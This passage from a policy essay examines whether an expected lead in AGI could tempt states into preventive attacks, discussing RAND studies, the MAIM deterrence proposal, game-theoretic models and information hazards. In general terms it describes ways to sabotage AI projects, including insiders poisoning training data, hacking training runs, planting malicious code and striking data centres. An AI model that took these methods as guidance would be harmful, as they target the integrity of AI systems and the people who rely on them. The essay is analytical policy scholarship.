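If every laboratory kept to such a limit, none could gain a decisive lead by exceeding it. But it is hard to measure ability and to force unwilling laboratories to comply. A country that suspected its rival of cheating would have the same reason to race as before.

The same month, the British government called for humans to keep control of AI. Britain has little chance of winning the race, which makes restraint easier for its government to support.

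### The verdict by stage

| Stage | Leadership claim | Decisive-lead claim |
|---|---|---|
| Published argument | Reached | Reached, in essays and think-tank memos |
| Professional discussion | Reached | Reached among AI researchers and analysts, with little public sign of it among serving officers |
| Staff study | Reached | Partly reached: Congress ordered a study of AGI and of adversaries' pursuit of it, but mainly for defence |
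| Option put to leaders | Reached | Partly reached: a commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, but no official proposal to disable rivals' AI is known |
| Adopted policy | Reached, from the 2022 chip controls onward | Not reached on the public record |

The argument for racing to build superhuman AI has thus reached further into government than the argument for attacking someone else's attempt to build it. The commissioners made the case for racing to Congress in 2024, while the proposals to disable foreign projects have not moved beyond two think tanks. By comparison, Truman received the Crossroads board's case for striking first about two and a half years after the first atomic test.

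AI thinkers have probably had more influence on this debate than Russell or Burnham had on military planners. The officials who ask about self-improving AI are repeating a distinctive idea, and some of them are known to have read or worked with the people who developed it. So far, that influence has produced questions, studies and competing proposals for limits. The classified annex to Hegseth's strategy could change that, as could decisions in Beijing or inside a company. The steering committee may give the first official American answer to Banks's question about an enduring lead in its January 2027 report, unless it puts the answer in a classified annex.

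## Would a coming AI lead tempt a rival to attack first?

Senator Banks had reason to ask about Chinese sabotage, because a country that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead in AI has much the same motive to attack as the American officers who wanted to bomb Soviet atomic plants. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether that motive could lead to war.

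They asked what states would do if rapid progress towards AGI continued, leaving aside whether anyone can build it. In their framework, the temptation to attack depends on how large a shift in power a state expects, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

These four variables match the terms of the inequality used earlier for the atomic monopoly:

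*p* > *C*-now / *C*-later + (1 − *q*).

The expected shift in power largely determines *C*-later, the harm that a state foresees if it waits. *C*-now is the harm from acting preventively, and *q* is the chance that the action works. The chance of conflict is *p*, which is close to 1 for a state that believes conflict is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash count "excessive coercive demands" from a stronger rival as a form of conflict, so *p* includes the chance that the rival dictates terms without starting a war. This broad definition of conflict fits AI, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage might get what it wanted without fighting.

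The main finding of a later version of the paper, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, is that the danger peaks when leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military edge. It is greater still if they think the change will come quickly and the first state's advantage will last. A state that expects slow change can hope to catch up, so it has less reason to fight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that missile strikes on a rival's data centres have an expected harm of 50, mostly from the risk of nuclear war, and a 60 percent chance of working. If a leader puts the harm of losing the race at 100, striking looks better than waiting only if the chance of losing exceeds 90 percent. That is 50 divided by 100, plus the 40 percent chance that the strikes fail and the race is lost anyway. A leader who thinks that losing would mean the end of the country might put the harm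 at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 45 percent. The two leaders differ only in what they believe about AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the danger depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", which is why people disagree about how much to tell them.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which may make the leader more dangerous than its rival. In terms of the inequality, a possible reason is that a state that already had AGI might expect to lose less by attacking and to be more likely to succeed, which lowers *C*-now and raises *q*. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent with ordinary weapons.

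Strategists in Washington have also considered attacking to stop a rival from getting AGI first. In late summer 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, urged the American government to study how to prevent China from winning the race. His options ran from diplomacy and theft to missile strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China had AGI. The United States was then some months ahead, but Stokes worried about a surprise Chinese breakthrough. He also wanted officials to consider whether such strikes would start a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of what somebody might do with them later.

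Exercises offer some evidence of how people act on these beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series that RAND ran about the day after a country develops AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. In Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start, so these games are better evidence of how people reason than of how often leaders would act on that reasoning.

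The reasoning may also start from a mistaken belief that moving first would bring an advantage. According to lecture notes on the causes of war from MIT OpenCourseWare, real advantages from moving first in a war are very rare, but states often believe they have found one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the temptation to attack is much stronger than Burdette and Demelash do, and they want to base a system of deterrence on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they argued that no great power could accept a rival's bid for superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its system, and if it lost control, the system might threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished.

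They described a ladder of possible attacks. A state would begin with espionage to find out how far the rival had got. It could then try covert sabotage, such as paying an insider to tamper with training data or hacking in to degrade a training run. Open cyberattacks on power plants or the systems that cool the chips came next. Missile strikes on data centres were near the top, although the three thought these would probably be unnecessary. The last step was a wider conflict involving targets unrelated to AI. They claimed that because sabotage is fairly easy, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

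The inequality helps explain why a state would start at the bottom. It assumes that a failed attack makes the later conflict certain, which is plausible for missiles. A failed cyberattack, especially a secret one, might leave the chance of conflict about where it was. In that case attacking looks worthwhile when

*p* > (*C*-now / *C*-later) / *q*.

Suppose a cyberattack does its attacker 1 unit of harm, losing the race does 100, and the attack has a 20 percent chance of working. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of losing the race would otherwise be above 5 percent. If a failed attack made that loss certain, the threshold would be 81 percent. A government that would never fire missiles at an American data centre might therefore be willing to hack one. This makes the claim that MAIM already exists believable for espionage and minor sabotage, but much less so for anything that would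 stop a determined superpower.

The name MAIM imitates Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state attacks in retaliation, whereas under MAIM it attacks before the rival has done anything except build a computer system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they call MAIM a form of pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions used here, most such attacks would be preventive, because a half-trained AI poses no imminent threat of attack.

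Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotaging it self-defence. Anderson reasoned the same way in his 1947 report. Their argument has a somewhat better basis than his, because the kind of project they have in mind might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent in one step. But the accused state would be training software inside its own borders, often for commercial reasons, and its rival would have to guess how it meant to use the result.

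### Could sabotage stop a superpower?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), published the first detailed criticism that same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr has since restated their objections and proposed an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Mazarr does not consider the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Both could be right, because they are describing different tasks. Spoiling one training run might require access to only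 one site, but destroying a country's ability to start another would require hundreds of attacks.

The value of a delay depends on how the attacker uses it. An attack that sets the leader back a year helps a rival that is eight months behind, provided the leader does not respond with a similar attack. It helps much less if the attacker is a country such as Russia, which has little prospect of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in this position might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

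An attacker would also need to know when to act. The RAND critics see no obvious threshold and doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They say vaguer threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

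The leading country could approach the proposed line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month and never giving its rival a clear moment to object. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares this tactic to slicing a salami. The line could also be crossed too fast for a rival to respond, because a recursion might take only days or weeks, as David Abecassis of MIRI has argued. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary.

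Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state would lose its project by giving it up or through successful sabotage, but if it carries on, the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its defiance would reveal its intentions and justify harsher measures. This reply works only if the state fears those measures more than losing its AI, and measures it fears that much are also the most likely to start a war.

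The critics worry most about what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with growing suspicion and might attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed warnings, talks about red lines and inspections would reduce it. They are right that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous even without MAIM. But a government that announces it will attack when a line is crossed stakes its reputation on doing so, and may find it harder to hold back when the evidence is unclear.

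Delaney's main contribution is to break the argument into three steps and estimate the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks caused such a delay, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work roughly as its inventors describe.

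By the same figures, the chance that China attacks with real effect and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, a result Delaney does not dwell on. Some of those attacks might be hacking that the United States endures while it races on, so this is not an estimate of the chance of war, but it is still high for a policy meant to produce stability.

Delaney is doubtful partly because the leader could keep going in several ways, such as by moving its work into hardened underground sites or training one model across many sites. But he also notes that a saboteur could plant malicious code in an American system, or simply claim to have done so, and leave the Pentagon afraid to trust its own AI. At the extreme, nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. The United States would probably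 treat such an attack as the start of a nuclear war because of the widespread damage to its civilian economy.

### Why leaders might not act

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, three philosophers and political theorists, gave a more cautious account of the danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They argue that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken by its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, and the third is new.

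They give several reasons to doubt that leaders would start a war. First, superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes preventive war less likely, but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI. Second, an attack might not work. Third, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside.

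Leaders may also come to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that even the likely winner has less chance of a decisive advantage than it seems because, for example, rivals could steal the technology. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Another essay in this series, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that an army with AGI would still face most of the obstacles to a decisive victory over a great power. It concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers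 accept this.

Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear were groundless. They also point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and both may expect to win. One may not know that the other has already hacked its systems.

Rendall and colleagues also don't think nuclear weapons rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They add that AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that the early stages of this process may have begun. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Delaney likewise thinks that attacks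 on data centres in America would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had started.

For now, the beliefs that would make an attack likely seem uncommon in both governments. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. These judgements rest largely on what people say in public, and the beliefs could change quickly after a dramatic breakthrough.

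### Making an attack less worthwhile

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Root (2026) used game theory to analyze the race between the United States and China. He started with a simple game, added features one at a time, and worked out each side's best strategy. He found that mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side would gain by changing course alone. Adding a "wonder weapon" or the option of striking first made the rivalry less stable. When he added dangers that both countries share, such as the misuse of AI or loss of control over it, he found conditions under which they might cooperate to stop the spread of AI.

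A much cruder game shows how sabotage can be the best choice for each side and bad for both. Suppose that sabotage takes 3 points from the victim and 1 from the saboteur, who also gains 2 because the rival falls behind. Each side then gains a net point by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, but if both do it, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. The result depends on the payoffs. If the victim's project became more dangerous to everyone after the attack, for instance, sabotage might no longer benefit the saboteur.

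RAND researchers have also looked for ways to make an attack pointless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States stop treating AGI mainly as a race to win or slow down. They want it to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can "ride out" whatever happens. Their proposal draws on developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable during the Cold War. Wohlstetter advised protecting American bombers in the 1950s for a similar reason, since an enemy gains little by attacking something that will survive.

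Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds diplomacy. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI and would watch each other closely. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and would protect its data centres and infrastructure. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would justify a desperate attack. If progress is sudden instead, the promises would be harder to keep just when the two countries needed them.

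Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening data centres in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on each country's projects remaining visible and vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash, in a passage that Clark quotes, take nearly the opposite view and recommend data centres that are "dispersed, hardened, and redundant". Hardening lowers *q* in the inequality and so makes an attack look less attractive. Until the work is finished, though, a rival that relies on being able to disable American AI, and sees the United States moving it underground, may be tempted to attack before it loses that ability. The safest time to disperse data centres is therefore probably early, while few leaders think AI will be decisive.

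Diplomats have at least begun to talk about AI, which was among the topics for discussion when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. If they are right, a promise not to attack would be easier to keep, because neither side would be building what the other most feared.

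### An AI lead and the atomic monopoly

| | Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | American AI lead in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lead | Four years, though some American officials expected far longer | Months, by most estimates |
| Visibility of the rival's progress | Poor: the first Soviet test came sooner than American officials expected | Good for released models, poor for secret models and new algorithms |
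| Physical targets | A few secret plants deep inside the Soviet Union | Large, visible data centres, many in number, and chip factories in Taiwan |
| Rival's power to retaliate | No atomic bombs, but an army able to overrun Western Europe | Nuclear weapons that can reach American cities |
| Who holds the lead | One government, with the president in control of the bombs | Several competing companies |

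A short lead makes an attack less tempting in one respect, because a country that is only months behind can expect to catch up. The Soviet Union was much further behind in 1945, and it responded by spying on the American project and building its own bomb. It had no practical way to bomb American atomic plants, so this is limited evidence about what China would do. Still, a country usually risks much less by copying the leader than by fighting it. But if a lead did start to grow quickly, governments would have very little time to check their information or negotiate, whereas Truman had four years to decide what to do about the Soviet bomb.

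Uncertainty about the size of the lead probably raises the danger of a first attack. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. A Chinese analyst who tested only the public models would underestimate the American lead. One who knew the unreleased models existed but not how good they were might overestimate it, much as many American officers in 1947 overestimated their own country's stock of bombs. Companies may hold a model back because they consider it unsafe, but Beijing might not be able to tell this apart from a government keeping a weapon secret.

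Data centres are easier to find and to hack than Soviet atomic plants were, which makes an attack more tempting. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. Iran was attacking an enemy's assets in an existing war, not trying to stop anyone from building AGI, but the attack makes it harder to argue that data centres are off limits. An attack is less tempting because there are many data centres and several competing companies, so destroying one company's computers would leave the others running.

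Private ownership of the leading AI projects makes a government's promises of restraint less reliable. Truman could decide by himself not to use his atomic bombs. A president who promised China that the United States would not cross a certain line in AI research would have to make several companies obey, and might not find out until afterwards that one had crossed it. But Chinese leaders may be less afraid of a lead held by companies selling software than of one held by the Pentagon. That reassurance would disappear if the government took over the leading projects, as supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI have proposed.

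The rival's nuclear weapons lower the danger more than anything else in the table. If China attacked American data centres, or the United States attacked Chinese ones, the attacker could lose its own cities. The threat of retaliation is a strong restraint as long as both sides believe their nuclear forces would survive an attack. It would weaken if one side came to believe that the other's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and intercept its missiles. A frightened government might then put its forces on higher alert or let computers decide when to launch, as Rendall and colleagues fear weaker states could do. It would also have reason to act before the other side could disarm it, because its threats would be worth little afterwards.

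## Does public discussion spread the idea or check it?

If leaders are likely to attack only when they believe a lead in AI would be decisive, anyone who convinces them of this may make war more likely. In October 2025 Clark described this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to officials how powerful AI may become, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He expected most people to answer that keeping officials uninformed is crazy, but he did not think that answer was "ironclad".

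Clark left the question open. His practical suggestion, making data centres harder to attack, would help regardless of what leaders believed. In the same newsletter, he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and wrote that "people should say what they think", so he seems to favour candour. His company also benefits when officials take AI seriously.

### How talk could do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), published three years before *Superintelligence*, lists ways in which true information can cause harm. A general idea can be dangerous without any details, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible knows where to look. AI companies saw this happen after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see from the release that the approach succeeded,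 and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later.

Bostrom also warned about drawing attention to ideas that are already public. An enemy has more ways to do harm than it can study, so a debate about a country's greatest weakness helps the enemy choose which to study. Chinese officials could always read about preventive war, but when well-connected Americans publish a list of ways to disable a data centre, those officials also learn which options Americans take seriously.

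A third danger is that public discussion could weaken the norm against preventive war. Many norms survive because people expect one another to follow them, and Bostrom noted that merely questioning a norm can weaken it. Respected analysts could have this effect if they treated attacks on data centres as one policy option among many.

Bostrom limited his definition of an information hazard to true information, so it may not cover the claim that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, which may be false. But he allowed for cases in which a true fact misleads someone who combines it with a false belief. A leader might learn, correctly, that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and assume, wrongly, that missiles could stop a rival's project. When partial information is the problem, Bostrom's remedy is sometimes to provide the rest.

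In the previous section's example, a leader who put the harm of losing the race at 1,000, the harm of missile strikes at 50 and the strikes' chance of working at 60 percent would favour striking once the chance of losing exceeded 45 percent. If an adviser persuaded this leader that the strikes had only a 20 percent chance of working, the threshold would rise to 85 percent, which is 5 percent plus the 80 percent chance of failure. That is close to the 90 percent threshold of the leader who thought losing would do only 100 units of harm. A leader who believes in the power of AI but thinks an attack would probably fail can therefore be almost as cautious as a sceptic.

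Worry about talk of an AI race in particular goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in late 2017, a few months after China's State Council announced its plan to lead the world in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that both the rhetoric of a race and an actual race would make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambitions and companies' competition for a few talented researchers.

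Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how belief in an AI race could start one. One government invests in AI because it thinks it is in a race. Its rival sees the investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more, which the first government takes as proof that it was right. Both end up less safe, even if each wants only to defend itself. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, similarly charge that American technologists are lowering safety standards in the name of a race.

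Some readers have complained that *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* present what their authors want as inevitable. MAIM is especially open to this complaint because a forecast of deterrence also works as a threat. If a former head of Google writes that great powers will sabotage one another's AI projects, Chinese officials have reason to prepare for sabotage, and their preparations will make the forecast look correct.

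It is less clear that American talk has pushed China into a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the talk to 2017, when Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. Yet the Chinese government's AI+ plan, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power. After about nine years, this talk seems to have changed policy much more in Washington than in Beijing.

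Transformer reports one sign of harm in China. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening of Trump's AI Action Plan, with its talk of a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The evidence is a single remark, reported by a writer who opposes the race narrative. But such harm would be hard to see from abroad, because people who lose these arguments inside a government have little reason to publicise their defeat.

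### Why silence might be worse

If Russell and Burnham had kept quiet, officers such as Anderson would probably still have argued for striking first. Silence about self-improving AI in 2010 might have done more to keep that idea from officials, because it reached them from outside government. But by 2026 the vice president and members of Congress had already encountered the idea, and silence after that could keep officials from hearing the objections to it.

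Attempts to suppress an idea can also make it more attractive. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer. It became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A rival that discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and study it harder.

Secrecy also gives power to the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that insiders gain status from access to deeper secrets and naturally come to see publication as a danger. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A small group with a classified plan to disable a rival's AI could be wrong about the plan and still sincerely believe that outside criticism would help the rival.

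Arbel and Tokson want more open debate about dominance but less talk of a race. They argue that an AI race has no finish line, because rivals soon copy whatever the leader invents. A lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials who want any of these should say so and let the public judge, because voters cannot tell from the slogan "speed wins" that they might be supporting a war.

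Keeping leaders uninformed may not prevent an attack. As Rendall and colleagues note, officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. But a dramatic breakthrough could change their minds within days. In the middle of a crisis, they would then have to consider for the first time whether to attack, probably with advice from whoever had prepared a plan.

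A rough calculation shows what candid and cautious people disagree about. Suppose that if everyone keeps quiet, leaders have a chance *u* of reaching the idea unaided, and nobody criticises it when they do. If writers discuss it openly, leaders are certain to meet it, but critics remove a share *k* of the danger. Open discussion then makes war less likely when

*k* > 1 − *u*.

If leaders have a 90 percent chance of reaching the idea unaided, critics need to remove a little more than 10 percent of the danger for public discussion to lower it overall. If the chance is 20 percent, they need to remove more than 80 percent. For the American air force in 1947, the chance was close to 100 percent. For AI it has risen over time, partly because of public discussion. That rise weakens the case for silence now, but it does not prove that the people who first published the argument were right to publish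 it.

### The test of 1950

We can plausibly estimate *k* from the nuclear record for one week. After Matthews and Anderson spoke in public, the administration disowned Matthews, Vandenberg removed Anderson, and Truman condemned preventive war in a national broadcast. Secret advocacy met no such response. The Joint Chiefs sent Truman the Crossroads board's proposal in 1947 without trying to discredit it, and military staffs kept studying ways to coerce or attack the Soviet Union until 1954.

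Truman wrote in his memoirs that many military men had advocated preventive war, and answered that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", as Gentile records. He had received the Crossroads proposal before Matthews spoke, but his best-known rejection of preventive war came only afterwards. Publicity seems to have forced him to state American policy plainly.

Publicity also spread the idea, as Brodie told Anderson in his letter. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard. But there is little evidence that it did much damage. Neither Project Control nor the Advance Study Group is known to have drawn on Anderson's interview. Some civilians may have become more willing to support a war, but no poll from that month measures the change.

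Secrecy did not silence every critic. Ridgway, the army chief of staff, was able to protest in May 1954 because he saw the study group's paper as a member of the Joint Chiefs, and Dulles set out his objections in a closed meeting that December. A secret debate can work well when its critics have high rank, but this depends on luck, because a different army chief of staff might not have objected.

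Public advocacy does not always meet resistance. Hillary Clinton's 2016 promise to use force to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb drew almost no debate. Public calls for preventive war met resistance in 1950 because the government had a settled policy and defended it within days. The most important missing evidence is from Moscow. If Soviet leaders believed Matthews's speech and not Truman, the speech did harm that American records would not show.

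### Airstrikes in *Time*

Yudkowsky's *Time* article of March 2023 is a more recent test. He wrote that governments should fear a violation of his proposed moratorium more than a war between nations, and should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

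Many readers mocked the article, and some accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence. He answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, not private attacks. Some people who worked on AI policy considered the passage about airstrikes one of the worst things anyone had done to their cause, because opponents could quote it to make all concern about AI look extreme.

People closer to the national security establishment were less shocked by the idea of force. They took it for granted that a state may use its armed forces against a grave threat, and American officials had already said that some cyberattacks could justify a military response. These readers thought the article failed to explain, among other things, how governments would agree on a treaty, track the chips and detect violations, and what they would try before sending bombers.

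In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put missile strikes on data centres near the top of their ladder of possible attacks. Some readers who followed AI safety praised them for their openness about this. By late summer 2026 Stokes was urging the American government to study such strikes on China. The timing alone does not show that Yudkowsky's idea spread from a magazine to the strategists in two or three years.

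The order of events does not prove this. When Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility of strikes on data centres, they cite a 2019 paper on AI safety by Alexey Turchin, David Denkenberger and Brian Patrick Green, published four years before the *Time* article. Strategists could also have reached the idea independently, because Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and anyone who compared AI with nuclear weapons could think of bombing data centres. Meanwhile, AI had become much more capable, data centres had grown into obvious targets, and officials had more reason to worry about both.

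The arguments also differ. Yudkowsky wanted to enforce a ban that would apply to everyone, including the United States. Under MAIM, states would threaten strikes to stop a rival from gaining dominance, and Stokes was thinking about how to keep China from winning. Yudkowsky might have shaped the later proposals indirectly, by making an airstrike on a data centre a familiar idea. But the mockery he received might equally have made other writers slower to mention it. Early drafts of the later papers, or their authors' accounts of what changed their minds, would be much better evidence than the dates.

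The difference in how the two proposals were received is more useful for understanding how such ideas become acceptable. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI would end in disaster, mentioned airstrikes in a few sentences. "Superintelligence Strategy", published in 2025, had a former head of Google among its co-authors. It placed the strikes in a sequence of measures that defence analysts would recognise, and it was also easier for a government to use.

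### Ways to discuss striking first

Writers can separate analysis from advocacy. A researcher who thinks China would probably sabotage an American project can present that as a forecast, preferably with a probability, and argue elsewhere about whether the United States should rely on it. Delaney's estimates for MAIM are a good example. The Joint Chiefs did something similar with nuclear weapons when they marked off the Crossroads paragraphs on striking first and left the decision to Truman. Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks, thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which ones to accept, according to Khlaaf and Myers West.

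When analysts describe an extreme option calmly, without arguing for or against it, they can make it look ordinary. A researcher who expects an attack to be a disaster may also reasonably feel that a neutral description is a kind of dishonesty. AI companies would find it hardest to separate analysis from advocacy, because their executives forecast the technology, sell it and lobby for policies that favour it.

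Advocates should also say what would prove them wrong. Anderson's condition, that war be inevitable, was little help because nobody could observe whether it was met. Sleeper's team chose a better condition, American superiority, which intelligence officers could at least try to measure. Someone who argues for a decisive lead in AI could say that the case fails if rivals stay within a few months of the leader, or if their nuclear submarines remain hidden.

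In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that a rival's AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could stop it by force without starting a general war. An official who reads this knows which two claims to check before approving an attack.

Publishing the conditions under which sabotage would fail can weaken the threat of sabotage. Bostrom notes that information sometimes makes it harder for a state to make credible commitments, and a government that relies on the threat will not want its advisers to publish those conditions. Rivals would also learn what to protect, but that may be acceptable, since a country that trusts its defences has less reason to attack first.

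Publishing the case against a proposal has clear nuclear precedents. NSC-68, written by Nitze's group, set out the advocates' best argument before rejecting it, but the paper was secret. *Time* did the same for a mass audience in 1950. Katzke and Futerman have likewise argued against an AI race using its supporters' own assumptions.

A published rebuttal also introduces the original argument to people who had never heard it, and some of them will remember only the argument. Rebutting an argument inside a government takes time and money. Sleeper's academic critics lost their contracts within months, though some came back. A classified study of attacks on AI projects would need critics who had full access and whose jobs did not depend on the study's sponsor. It would also need a rule that their dissent goes to the president along with the plan.

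Leaders can disavow first strikes openly, as Truman did in 1950 and Eisenhower in 1954. For AI, the promise would have to name particular acts, because leaders can stretch words such as "aggression" and "imminent" to get around a general promise not to attack first. A president could promise not to fire missiles at data centres unless another country attacked first, and say whether the promise covered hacking. A company could promise not to use its AI to disable competitors. That promise has no close nuclear precedent, because no American company controlled atomic bombs.

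A government that disavows a threat gives up whatever leverage it provided, which supporters of MAIM would consider a serious loss. The disavowal may also fail to reassure a rival, since a leader can lie or a successor can change the policy. It is more believable when the government sacrifices something to support it. Anderson's removal gave Moscow some reason to believe Truman, but Matthews stayed in office until the following summer.
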